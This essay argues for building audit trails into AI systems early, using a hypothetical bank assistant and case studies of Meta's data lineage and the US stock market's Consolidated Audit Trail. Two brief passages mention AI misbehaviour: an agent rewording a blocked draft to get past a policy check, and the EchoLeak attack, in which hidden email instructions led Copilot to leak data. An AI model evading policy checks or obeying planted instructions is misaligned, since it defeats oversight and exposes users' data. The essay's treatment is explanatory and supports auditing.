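# Building audit trails into AI systems before the law requires them

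## What an audit trail of an AI system records

An audit trail is a chronological record of events and decisions that lets an outsider reconstruct what a system did and who authorised it. For an AI system, it covers the data used to build the model, the exact model in use and its settings, the system's exchanges with users, the actions it took, and the approvals people gave. Most organisations that build or use AI already hold some of this information, but they may not be able to put it in order after something has gone wrong.

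*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses an invented case to explain why audit trails are needed. A retail bank offers its customers BankGPT, an assistant that answers mortgage questions, while human loan officers make the final lending decisions. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that learns from text to produce text. The outside company that developed the model is its provider, and the bank that puts it to use is the deployer. After a risk committee approves the model and the training data, the bank's team fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on old customer service transcripts and the bank's mortgage policies. Engineers then write prompt templates, choose the settings that control the length and variety of the answers, and connect the assistant to the product catalogue to look up current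 rates. They release it to some of the bank's web and mobile users.

Months later, a loan officer passes on a complaint about a mortgage the assistant recommended. The customer followed its guidance, but the bank's underwriters judged the mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile. Compliance staff have to find out which model was answering that day, with which prompt and settings, whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix, and who had approved all of this. Ojewale and colleagues observe that in many organisations this information is scattered across experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and email threads.

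### Five kinds of record

Data lineage is a map of how data moves from the point of collection through every table, dataset and model that uses it. It depends on provenance, the documented origin and history of a dataset, model or output. At the bank, lineage would link the fine-tuned model to the specific transcripts and edition of the mortgage policy used to train it. Investigators would learn whether that edition was already out of date when the team trained on it, but not whether that model was the one that answered the customer.

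An audit trail needs to record the model version, meaning the exact set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A hash is a good way to distinguish one version from another. It is a short fingerprint that software computes from data, and it changes if the data changes. The trail also needs to record the configuration, which is everything besides the weights that shapes the system's behaviour in use, such as the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions), sampling settings, tools and filters. Both records need dates, because a bank can leave the weights alone for a year and still change the system's advice by editing a template.

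The interaction record holds the inputs and outputs of the system's exchanges with its users. Without it, a bank often could not reproduce a reply to a customer, even if it knew the version, the configuration and the customer's question. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. He set the temperature to zero, the setting at which a model always picks its highest-scoring next token (a word or piece of a word). The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

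Rerunning a prompt may not reproduce the original reply, because servers process many users' requests in batches whose size depends on traffic. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because computers round at each step, a different order gives a slightly different sum. Occasionally the difference changes which token the model chooses, and the text after that token changes too. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of one prompt in five batch arrangements, in which one output departed from the prompt's solo run at token 58 and the other four matched it. A rerun may well return the original reply, but a bank that has kept no copy cannot tell whether it did.

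He also found that fixing the order of addition made all 1,000 answers identical, though in a separate speed test the improved version took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. A bank that rents its model would need the provider to have been running it this way already when the disputed conversation took place. Providers also change the systems behind their interfaces without notice, which is one reason *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises researchers to archive raw outputs.

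An action log matters once a system takes actions as well as answering questions. It records what an AI agent (a system that pursues a task by using tools) saw, which tools it called, with what permissions, and what the tools returned. BankGPT uses a tool in this way whenever it looks up a rate, and if the catalogue returned the wrong rate, the fault may lie there and not in the model. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller example, in which a company's agent reads customer records and then sends an email. A log of only those two actions would omit that a policy check had blocked an earlier draft, that the agent had reworded it and tried again, and that a person had approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary run from one in which the agent got around the policy.

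Recording what an agent read is as important as recording what it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email containing hidden instructions. Public advisories described the attack, but investigators would need the email itself, the intermediate prompts and the outputs to establish why the model followed those instructions.

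The remaining record is of human decisions, which technical logging cannot produce. A deployment log can show when a version went live, but not whether the person who released it had the authority to. Ojewale and colleagues distinguish approvals, risk waivers (permission to depart from a standard control, within limits of time or scope) and attestations (formal statements, for example that a licence covers the training data). Each entry names the person who decided, the reason, what the decision applies to, any conditions, and the supporting documents.

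An organisation can keep all five kinds and still lack the evidence an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues list what an auditor has to establish: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. A system can fail on any one of these while passing the rest. They also prove that if a software-checkable rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the system obeyed it, however many events the log holds. For example, if a rule requires the user's approval before a certain tool is used, a log with no field for approvals cannot show whether the system complied.

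### Fields and stages

Ojewale and colleagues accordingly give every event the same core fields:

- an identifier for the event, and its time
- the system concerned, and the actor (the person or program behind the event)
- the type of event
- identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment
- a free-form field for details
- two hashes that tie the entry to the one before it, and an optional digital signature

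The hashes make the trail tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect later alterations, though nothing necessarily prevents them. The shared identifiers are most useful in an investigation. The bank's staff could use them to filter for one deployment around the date of the complaint and get a single timeline of training, testing, release, template changes and approvals. An industry could also add its own rules to the core, such as requiring an approval before every completed deployment, and software could then flag a release that lacked one.

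The events run across the whole life of the system, and no single organisation sees them all.

| Stage | What the trail records | Who would hold it in the mortgage case |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and base model | Sources and licences of the data, filtering, dataset versions, training settings, test results, decisions to train and release | Provider |
| Choice of base model | Exact version, licence limits, intended and excluded uses, accountable owner | Bank |
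| Adaptation and evaluation | Fine-tuning data, human feedback, versions of prompts and filters, scope and results of tests, release decision | Bank |
| Deployment | Version and configuration in service, dates, user groups, who may change the system or roll it back | Bank |
| Monitoring and incident response | Usage, periodic checks, complaints, who handled them, what they decided | Bank, with the provider for changes to the base model |

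The last stage also includes the retention period, which is how long an organisation keeps a record before deleting it. For the part of the history that the provider holds, Ojewale and colleagues suggest signed references. If the provider agreed, it would publish version identifiers and hashes, and an auditor could check that the two companies' records fit together without reading the provider's confidential material. The researchers have built a small Python library that writes such events from common training and serving tools, enough to show that the software is feasible. They leave the question of how developers and auditors would use the trails in practice to future research.

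### Model cards, debugging logs and the question of cause

Two more familiar kinds of documentation overlap with an audit trail. A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, test results and limits, usually at release. It describes the model at one moment, so a card for BankGPT could be fully accurate on launch day and contain nothing about a template that somebody edited four months later.

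Debugging logs run continuously and contain much of the same raw material as an audit trail. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) counts as a log any record generated by using an AI system, including inputs, outputs, tool calls and timestamps. But engineers write debugging logs for other engineers. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), each piece of code emits what its programmer thought useful, in a loose format, with no guarantee that the result is complete or unaltered. It says an audit record, by contrast, has a fixed structure and must capture the whole decision. The paper criticises the common practice of labelling an ordinary log stream "compliance" and treating the job as done. Developers and auditors also need different information. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes giving developers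 detailed traces and errors, and giving auditors the policy versions, the scope of each credential and a record of when a person overrode the system.

Even a complete audit trail shows only the order of events, not their causes, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an engineer changed BankGPT's prompt template the day before a customer got bad advice. The change may have caused the bad advice, or the assistant might have given the same advice without it. The bank would still have to interview staff and analyse its logs. If it still had the model, it could also run both templates many times and compare the answers. For this reason, Ezell and colleagues want developers to be able to give investigators access to the model version and runtime environment involved in the incident. An agent's written reasoning can also offer clues, though they caution that it does not always match the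 process that produced the output.

### Four premises for building early

The law does not always compel anyone to keep these records. NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), part of a report by a US government agency on AI accountability, quotes Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who observed that many agencies lack the authority to make companies retain data, code and models. The argument for keeping them anyway rests on four premises:

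1. Nobody can recreate some records afterwards.
2. A retrofit, meaning the addition of record-keeping to a system built without it, costs more than building it in.
3. Organisations can partly predict what regulators, courts and customers will ask for.
4. The benefit of the records exceeds their cost in privacy and security.

Cases from privacy law, financial regulation and the AI industry itself put these premises to the test. None of the four is self-evident.

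Some records, like BankGPT's lost reply, can't be recovered. An agent's context, all the text in front of the model when it acts, may also be lost. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that manipulated context may exist only briefly and not survive the incident. Routine deletion also destroys records. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, but the mortgage complaint arrives after months. Lost information about authorship can sometimes be recovered. Nian and colleagues describe a method for working out which of several agents wrote which part of a text after the logs are gone, and it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens correctly across the settings they tested. With every agent identifier removed, agent-level attribution was only 22 to 24 per cent. The method also has to be set up in advance, because it relies on a hidden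 statistical signal that the system plants in the text while generating it.

The claim that audit trails cost more to add later needs evidence of its own, even though it sounds like common sense. Software engineers have long held a similar belief about bugs, but *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) examined 171 commercial software projects and, in the great majority of its results, found no significant increase in the time needed to resolve issues that had waited longer. This does not refute the claim about audit trails, because all the projects used one particular development method and a missing record system is not a bug. Nian and colleagues measured the delay from a checkpoint that inspects each tool call and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, against the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. They took the measurement on a tool that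 some of them had built, and it does not include the engineers' labour or the cost of adding the checkpoint later.

The general principles of future legal requirements seem fairly predictable, but the details are harder to foresee. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, suggests in *GenAI*, its guidance for 2026, that firms might store prompt and output logs and track "which model version was used and when", but it requires neither. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, finds that regulators and standards bodies are converging on trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct a system's chain of decisions. Its examples include the EU's AI Act. Nian and colleagues found that a single missing field can make a rule impossible to check, so a company could anticipate the general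 principle correctly and still fail to record something an investigator asks for.

Audit records can also expose private information. A mortgage conversation may contain a customer's income and debts, and the Singapore Consensus relays a warning from Google that logs become targets for attackers. Ojewale and colleagues advise organisations to log as little personal content as possible and to prefer metadata to raw text. Their own software stores a hash of each request and response, with an optional short preview, and their design leaves fuller text to separate logs with tighter access. This protects the customer. The bank can use a hash to check whether a saved copy of the reply is genuine, but not to recover the words. Without the fuller log, the bank can prove that BankGPT answered the customer but cannot find out what it advised.

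## How Meta traced its users' data after the GDPR

Meta built most of its systems without data lineage and then spent years adding it. Its experience helps test the claim that record-keeping costs more to add later. Outsiders can check part of Meta's account against a leaked document and a court hearing, which show how much its engineers still could not say about their data in 2021 and 2022.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Under its principle of purpose limitation, set out in Article 5, a company may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later process it in ways incompatible with them. Facebook took phone numbers that users had supplied to secure their accounts with two-factor authentication and also used them for friend suggestions and advertising. Legal experts told the news outlet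 Vice that the GDPR specifically prohibits this kind of reuse.

A large company can hardly obey Article 5 of the GDPR without a map of its data flows, though the article does not mention one. Software may copy a phone number from a settings page to a log, from the log to a table, and from the table into a model's training data. A restriction on the settings page has no effect on the training data unless someone knows that the number came from that page. Carroll (2022), in *Leak Reveals Facebook Data Management At Odds with GDPR*, compares the regulation to a building code for data-processing factories, in which every flow can be traced along the conveyor belts. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 4 per cent of its global revenue, and can also order it to stop processing data in a certain way.

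### The leaked document

In 2021 privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team wrote a document advising the company's leadership. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, published its contents in April 2022, after Facebook had renamed itself Meta. The engineers wrote that they lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability over how our systems use data". They could not confidently make commitments such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose", though regulators expected them to. They compared user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake, and asked how anyone could get it back into the bottle.

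The engineers were worried about more than the GDPR. Engadget's *Leaked document indicates Facebook has little insight into how user data is handled* reports that they looked back on the "luxury" of dealing with new privacy laws one at a time. India, Thailand, South Africa and South Korea were now among the countries introducing their own rules.

One response was a product known internally as Basic Ads, which would let users opt out of having almost all their data used for advertising, including their posts, page likes and lists of friends. The engineers wrote that it had to be ready to launch in Europe by January 2022, but it had not launched when Motherboard published the document that April. It is unclear whether poor lineage caused the delay, and Facebook declined to comment on the product. But according to Carroll, the engineers expected that an efficient way to filter out the data of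 users who had opted out would take "multiple years" to build. He also quotes them as saying that certain opted-out data "is used in training but not in ranking or targeting". Opting out could therefore affect which advertisements a user saw while that user's data still went into training the models.

The engineers also proposed a way to regain control, which Computing describes in *Facebook has no idea what most of its user data is used for*. Data from tens of thousands of uncontrolled entry points would pass through a single "choke point", where software would label it with the purposes it could serve.

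A Meta spokesperson said that the document did not describe the company's "extensive processes and controls" and that it was inaccurate to read it as evidence of non-compliance. Two employees whom Meta made available to Motherboard conceded that Facebook did not have technical control over every piece of data, but said that some data already carried a flag recording that its owner had opted out. Meta's denial is compatible with the document, because the engineers' statement that they could not vouch for where data went did not identify an unlawful use. The engineers were also asking for investment, so they had a reason to describe the problem starkly.

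At a court hearing in March 2022, in a lawsuit over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a court-appointed expert, Daniel Garrie, asked what personal data Facebook held in 55 of its subsystems. The Intercept (2022) reports that Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, did not believe any single person could answer and said it would take a significant team effort. When Garrie asked for a diagram of where one subsystem stored its data, Zarashaw said the company's engineers produced few such documents and that the code was often its own design document. Meta responded that it was no surprise if one engineer did not know where all user data was.

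Facebook made these statements while it was trying to limit what it had to hand over. In a table of its systems prepared for Garrie that January, Facebook (2022) argued that collecting further detail about each system would take effort disproportionate to the needs of the case. One system in the table prepared training data for the models that rank advertisements. A former employee told Motherboard that the cost of fixing the problem gave Facebook legal cover, because it could plausibly claim not to know what it had. But Facebook's engineers described much the same ignorance in the 2021 document, which they wrote for their own management rather than a court.

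### Inventory, schemas and labels

Before Meta could trace data flows, it had to establish what it was tracing. Meta says in its account of the lineage system that this preparation took multiple years and covered millions of data assets. An asset can be a database table, a log, a web endpoint (an address where a server receives requests) or an AI model. The preparation had three parts.

Meta keeps a central catalogue that gives every asset a unique identifier, and software regularly compares the catalogue with what the company's systems actually hold. Each asset also has a schema, which lists its fields and the type of value each one contains. Meta reports more than 100 million schemas across over 100 data systems, all in one shared format.

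In the third part, annotation, Meta labelled each field by its meaning. In the company's running example, people who join the Facebook Dating app can state their religious views, and Meta labels that field as data about faith and spirituality. It uses the same label wherever the data appears, so a search for religious data does not depend on what each team called the column.

Starting late did the clearest damage to annotation. Meta first tried to label existing data automatically, with software that sampled the values and guessed what they were. But a 64-bit integer may be a timestamp or a user's identifier, and software can't tell which from the number alone. The guesses also arrived after developers had moved on, which caused confusion and unnecessary work. Meta then moved annotation earlier. Developers now describe a new asset in code when they create it, and the classifier checks or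 suggests labels. Software can still apply a label by itself if its confidence is above a set level.

Thousands of engineers contributed to this effort, which by Meta's account had lasted a decade. It must therefore have started before the GDPR took effect, and Meta was already several years into it when engineers wrote the 2021 document.

### From a dating profile to a ranking model

Meta promises to use users' religious views on Facebook Dating to suggest matches but not to personalise its other products. To keep that promise, its engineers have to follow the data from the moment a user enters it.

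The user's phone sends the answer to a web server, which writes it to a log and a database. Meta finds such steps partly by static analysis, in which software analyzes code without running it and maps where data could go. This covers paths that users rarely trigger, but it also reports flows that never happen, because some of the code never runs.

Meta therefore adds a check on live traffic, which it calls Privacy Probes. Engineers placed the probes in the shared software through which data enters and leaves its systems. For a sample of requests, a probe holds the incoming and outgoing values in memory and compares them. It also keeps the time, the identifiers of the assets and the chain of function calls as evidence. Meta gives three examples:

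| Value received | Value written to a log | Result | Confidence in the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atheist" | "Atheist" | Exact match | High |
| "Buddhist" | A longer entry containing "Buddhist" | Contained | High |
| A list: "Catholic", "Christian" | A count of 2 | No match | Low |

The count in the last row came from religious data, but it contains neither word in the list, so comparing the two values finds no match. To avoid losing such cases, Meta also saves every input-output pair within a request, whether or not the values match. These pairs include a lot of noise, and people have to review them. Sampling may also miss a flow for a long time if it occurs in very few requests.

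The data can pass from the log into Meta's data warehouse, which it uses for analysis and for training AI. Engineers there mostly process data with queries in SQL, a standard database language. A query specifies its inputs and outputs, so software can extract the data flows from logged queries without comparing any values. In Meta's example, a query takes data from a safety log and writes it to a training table, and the analysis follows the religion column from the log to a renamed column in the table. Some records show only what a job read or only what it wrote, so Meta matches them using the identifier of the job that ran.

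The last step is training. A training job's configuration file lists what goes into the model, which for the dating app's ranking model includes a training table and a score derived from users' religion. Software reads the file and links both to the model. Meta also records connections while jobs run, for example in the software that loads the data. This approach suits AI well because training transforms data far more than counting does. The configuration still identifies the table that went in, even though nobody could expect to find a user's religion by searching the model's weights for the word. The link does not show how much any one person's answer affected the model.

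Together, these signals form a lineage graph, a network of assets linked by data flows. The graph was too large to use directly, and Meta admits that it gave too little thought at first to the developers who had to work with the raw signals. It later built a tool that follows the data from a chosen source and stops wherever the evidence for a flow is weak. A developer then decides whether religious data really reached that point. If it did not, the tool drops that point and everything downstream of it.

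Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) extends the method to generative AI, using the company's AI glasses as the example. When an app calls a language model, the lineage system records the input, the output and which checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) produced it. The system also links warehouse tables to training jobs and to the checkpoints they produce. *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026) describes a graph with billions of connections across Meta's web, warehouse and AI systems.

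A probe can only observe requests that pass through it after engineers install it. Because Meta built its probes late, part of its record of data flows is missing the earlier years. Old code and surviving query logs may let a company work out some earlier flows, but it can no longer compare values from 2017 live.

### Policy Zones

Meta had long relied on lists of who may open each dataset and on what it calls point checks, which are conditions that programmers write into the code wherever it handles restricted data. According to Meta, these stopped working once its privacy requirements crossed dozens of systems. Engineers had to keep auditing the checks as the code changed. Access lists control who opens a dataset but not what happens to the contents afterwards, and they work only if data for different purposes is stored separately. Adding lineage, a map of data flows, helped engineers find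 copies of the data, but they still had to audit many assets one by one, and they learned of a forbidden transfer only after it had happened.

Policy Zones, the replacement, check each data flow as it occurs. Meta illustrates them with an invented rule that banana data may go into smoothies and fruit baskets but not banana bread. Engineers first label the banana database. When a request loads data from it, the system flags a violation because the request has no stated purpose. The engineers give the request the same label, which creates a zone around it, and the system now flags two logs that the request writes to. They label one log and stop sending banana data to the other. So far the system has only reported violations. Once none remain, the engineers turn on enforcement. If a programmer later adds a write to somewhere outside the zone, the system blocks it.

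In the data warehouse, new data must carry restrictions at least as strict as those on the data it came from. In Meta's example, a spam filter learns from information about messages, such as delivery times, but not from their content. The training job takes on the label of the data it reads, and everything it produces, including intermediate tables and the finished model, must carry that label too. For the AI glasses, a training job that uses protected data can start only if its purpose is permitted for every dataset involved. These checks apply to whole jobs and queries rather than single rows, which helps make them practical across tens of millions of data flows a day.

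Meta's engineers have been fairly open about what went wrong. Marsala (2025), in *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*, lists three early designs that looked sound and made for faster building, but had gaps that forced a redesign:

- passing policies along automatically from one service to the next
- using a single policy for every privacy requirement
- running all checks at one chokepoint in front of the data stores

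Meta's first policy language could express intricate rules, but engineers using it struggled to work out why it had blocked something, so Meta replaced it with simple labels. Checking data flows initially took too much computing power for Meta's busiest systems, but several rounds of changes made it ten times more efficient. Meta also built the supporting tools late, so engineers struggled to label their assets properly by hand, and someone had to correct the labels afterwards.

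The inheritance rule causes a different problem. If a job touches restricted data even incidentally, everything it produces inherits the restriction, so labels spread to data that does not need them. Meta calls this label creep. To limit it, engineers can use reclassification to stop a label from spreading under set conditions, such as a review by experts or a transformation that protects privacy. This brings judgement back into an automatic system, because someone has to decide, for instance, whether a count of religions is still religious data. An auditor would want a record of that decision as much as a record of the data flow.

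The warehouse system still had gaps when Meta described it. Jobs in general-purpose programming languages are harder to analyse than SQL, and for some of them the company had resorted to keeping the data separate. Meta also had no finished design to copy. In 2024 Kirti and Marsala noted in *Approaches and Challenges to Purpose Limitation across Diverse Data Uses* that the industry had no well-defined way to translate limits on the purposes data may be used for into code.

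### What the $8 billion paid for

The figure people most often cite for this work covers Meta's whole privacy programme, so it is too broad to be the cost of data lineage. In *Reflecting on Meta's $8 Billion Investment in Privacy* (2025), Michel Protti, the Meta executive in charge of the programme, puts its spending at more than $8 billion since 2019. Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) put the total at $5 billion in May 2023. Both are round numbers, but they imply that annual spending rose from roughly $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion. If so, the programme's cost did not fall after the first few years, as it would have for a one-off repair.

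Protti does not break down the $8 billion total, so the share spent on lineage is unknown. He lists accounts for teenagers, encrypted messaging and privacy indicators on headsets among the programme's achievements, as well as the infrastructure that includes lineage and Policy Zones. Staff are another large expense. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* counts over 3,000 people who work primarily on privacy. Each month, the company reviews an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices before launch. The total leaves out whatever Meta spent on cataloguing its data before 2019.

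The GDPR was also not the only reason for the spending. Protti attributes the privacy infrastructure "in large part" to Facebook's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The company paid a record $5 billion fine, separate from the $5 billion it later reported spending, and gave its board more responsibility for protecting user data (Insurance Journal, 2023). The order requires Meta to assess the risks of each new or modified product that uses consumer data and to document its safeguards, according to a summary by the Center for Digital Democracy (2025), an advocacy group. An independent assessor also looks for weaknesses in the privacy programme. In a letter about the first of these assessments, Facebook called the order a "watershed moment" and said it had chosen to rebuild the programme completely rather than add to the existing one.

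The effects of the GDPR and the FTC order are hard to separate. Policy Zones enforce purpose limitation, which is a GDPR principle, and Meta's engineers had European rules in mind when they set the date for Basic Ads in their 2021 document. But the FTC order brought a fine, a 180-day deadline and continuing outside scrutiny. Protti has described the summer of 2019, rather than the GDPR's arrival a year earlier, as the moment when the company realised it needed to invest ten times as much in privacy.

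### Whether earlier would have been cheaper

Meta's first lesson from the project is to "focus on lineage early". The company has an interest in telling the story this way, because it presents its privacy infrastructure as a competitive advantage and has regulators to persuade. In May 2023 the FTC accused it of continuing to break its privacy promises, including by letting outside developers access user data. Meta called the accusation a political stunt. Its engineers' accounts of failed designs, years of delay and a larger investment than planned are easier to believe, because they do not obviously benefit the company. The court hearing and the leaked document also support its description of the starting point. The evidence for its claims about the results is weaker. For instance, Meta says it measures how much of its data the lineage system covers, but its account of the system does not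 give the figure.

By "early", Meta means that engineers should understand the data flows before they try to enforce limits on them. This is advice about the order of work within a privacy project. Meta has not compared the costs of building lineage before and after a law, and such a comparison would have to include what the company gained by waiting. Carroll, a critic of Facebook, observes that its freely mixed pools of data were exceptionally good for making profitable inferences about users. Keeping stricter records from the start might have slowed the business that later paid for the retrofit.

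Building audit trails before the GDPR would not have spared Meta all its false starts. The three designs that Marsala describes failed even though Meta already knew the legal principle it had to satisfy, and a team working earlier would have known less. The best reason to start early is that data is easiest to label when the table is created. The developer who creates it knows whether a column of integers holds timestamps or user identifiers and can quickly write that down. Years later, Meta needed classifiers, expert reviewers and the help of the table's owner to recover the same fact.

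## The US stock market's Consolidated Audit Trail

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost nearly $1 trillion in value and then recovered it. Some shares fell to $1 while others rose above $100,000, according to a letter from Better Markets (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. Brokers and exchanges had recorded the day's trading, but in separate systems. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, could not explain the crash at the time and took months to reconstruct it.

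The SEC's remedy was the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a central database of orders in the US stock and options markets. The industry did not finish building it until 2024, and by then the SEC had begun to cut back the data the CAT collects.

### Records that did not fit together

For decades the SEC sent brokers questionnaires about particular trades, printed on blue paper. An electronic version replaced the paper in the late 1980s, and regulators still use it. These "blue sheets" cover only completed trades, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). They omit orders that a trader changed or canceled, which investigators need to detect spoofing. A spoofer places orders without meaning to trade, lets them move the price, and then cancels them.

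Two fuller audit trails existed by 2010, both built under legal settlements. The body that is now FINRA agreed in 1996 to build one for shares listed on Nasdaq, and a group of options exchanges agreed in 2000 to build another. Neither covered the whole market, and to combine them with other sources, staff had to convert everything to one format and then match records through shared fields. Staff could not reliably match records from two sources that had no suitable field in common, even if each source was complete.

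### How the trail follows an order

A broker or exchange must report to the CAT each time it creates, receives, passes on, changes, cancels or executes an order. The report includes the order's terms, such as the security, price, number of shares and any special handling instructions.

Suppose an investor asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares. The broker passes the order to a second firm, which sends 600 shares to one exchange and 400 to another. Each firm has its own identifier for the order, but the sender and the receiver both report every handover, so the central system can match their reports and link them in sequence from the first broker to the exchanges. The plan for the system calls this a "daisy chain". The system then gives the linked reports one identifier, which a regulator can use to retrieve the order's history from the investor's instruction to the last execution or cancellation.

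Firms make mistakes in their reports, so the process takes several days:

| Deadline (Eastern Time) | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 a.m., day 1 after the trade | Brokers and exchanges report |
| Noon, day 1 | The system tells them about errors |
| 8 a.m., day 2 | Regulators can see the raw data |
| 8 a.m., day 3 | Brokers and exchanges send corrections |
| 8 a.m., day 6 | Regulators can see the corrected, linked data |

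On this timetable, the SEC cannot track trades in real time through the CAT, although Better Markets suggests that a single repository makes this possible. If another flash crash happened, regulators could start reconstructing it within two days instead of having to gather the records first.

Identifiers show which events belong to the same order, but not which of two separate orders came first. Investigators depend on the firms' clocks for that. In a front-running case, for example, they must show that a trader bought shares before someone else's large order pushed up the price. If one firm's clock is a second fast, the records may reverse the order of events. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) describes the clock rules in the SEC's latest proposal. Most clocks would have to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, and those used only for manual orders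 and allocation reports within one second. Firms would check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep synchronisation logs for at least three years. Two clocks that each satisfy the 50-millisecond rule can still be 100 milliseconds apart, so investigators could not tell from timestamps alone which of two firms acted first if the recorded times differed by less than that.

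Regulators also need to recognise the same customer at different brokers. The plan the SEC approved in 2016 called for names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers and social security numbers. In 2020 the SEC allowed the exchanges to leave out social security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth. A broker now turns the social security number into a code and sends only the code. An isolated part of the system then turns the code into an identifier that is the same for that customer at every broker. A regulator can follow the customer's trading without knowing who the customer is, and has to ask a broker for the name. The method is less reliable for foreign customers, who may show different identity documents to different brokers and end up with several identifiers.

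### From rule to operation

In July 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to design and run the CAT jointly. The SEC approved their plan in November 2016, and in April 2020 it agreed to let brokers start reporting in five phases. FINRA shut down its older audit trail in September 2021, once it judged the new data good enough. In July 2024 the exchanges and FINRA told the SEC that the CAT was fully in place.

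That was 12 years after the rule and 14 after the crash. Ten months later, in May 2025, SEC chairman Paul Atkins ordered a comprehensive review of the system, including its cost and how much data it collects.

### Why it cost more than the estimate

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC to Review Trade Data Collection* (2025) reports that Atkins told a conference that costs were approaching $250 million a year and that investors ended up paying them. But the exchanges and FINRA cut the 2025 budget to about $228 million in May and $188 million in November. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

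Trading volume accounts for a large part of the difference. The 2016 plan assumed 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. In 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, more than ten times as many. Options produced a large increase in data because market makers keep updating the prices at which they will buy and sell. The options price feed carried 8.8 billion quotes on the median day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion in March 2025.

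Costs grew much less than the data did. The 2016 estimate works out to about $3.80 per million records, while the first 2025 budget divided by the 2024 volume comes to about $1.60. The comparison is rough, since the forecast and the later count may define a record differently, but it does not support the idea that the system simply became less efficient.

The design also made the CAT expensive. The system had to link orders before all the corrections were in, reprocess late records, store interim copies and offer regulators an online search tool. It also has to convert data submitted in several formats. From December 2024 the SEC relaxed many of the requirements, and the system's operators made savings of their own. The annual budget fell by $92 million between the first version for 2025 and the one for 2026, nearly half the amount by which it had exceeded the 2016 estimate. Changes to the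 requirements could not have made so much difference if trading volume were the only cause of the expense.

Each exchange has one vote on the committee that runs the CAT, as does FINRA, so a company that owns several exchanges can control several votes. FINRA complained in 2025 that four groups of exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers have no vote, only seats on an advisory committee whose advice the voting members can ignore. Yet under the current funding model, brokers pay two-thirds of the fees, split equally between those acting for buyers and those acting for sellers. The voting members therefore approve the budget knowing that others will pay most of it. The SEC cannot easily fix this by giving brokers a vote, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that only exchanges and FINRA may vote on committees of this kind.

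In July 2025, another appeals court threw out the SEC's order on the audit trail's funding model and sent the matter back to the agency. The SEC approved a replacement in March 2026. Under the new model, exchanges cannot create a new fee to pass their own share of the costs directly to brokers, and billing of brokers ends after March 2028. Eight days after the approval, the American Securities Association, an industry group that had won the 2025 case, filed a new challenge in the same court.

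### The dispute over personal data

Some opponents of the CAT would object to it even if it were cheap. They argue that a central record of people's investments attracts hackers and lets the government look through private finances without a warrant. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) quotes the head of the American Securities Association, who called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The article also reports that a lapse in the SEC's own handling of sensitive data strengthened calls to remove investors' identities.

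Better Markets replies that the collection is constitutional. In *United States v. Miller*, the Supreme Court held that a person has no reasonable expectation of privacy in records voluntarily given to a bank, and investors likewise have to give their orders to a broker. This is a serious legal argument, but people may reasonably object to the collection even if it is lawful. The government sought Miller's records because it was investigating him, whereas the CAT collects everyone's trades before anyone is under suspicion.

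Better Markets argues that removing personal data from the CAT does little for security, since hackers could steal the same details from banks and brokers. That is true for any one customer, but a thief would have to break into many firms to assemble what the CAT was meant to hold in one place. Better Markets has a stronger point about the alternatives. The SEC acknowledged that more encryption and better security could address the concern, but rejected that option because it might be costly for the industry.

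In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals. In January 2026 it made the change permanent, extended it to foreign individuals and to companies, and allowed the exchanges to delete the details already in the system. Regulators can still get a customer's name, address and taxpayer number by sending a broker a blue-sheet request, but this is slower, and they can no longer search the CAT by name.

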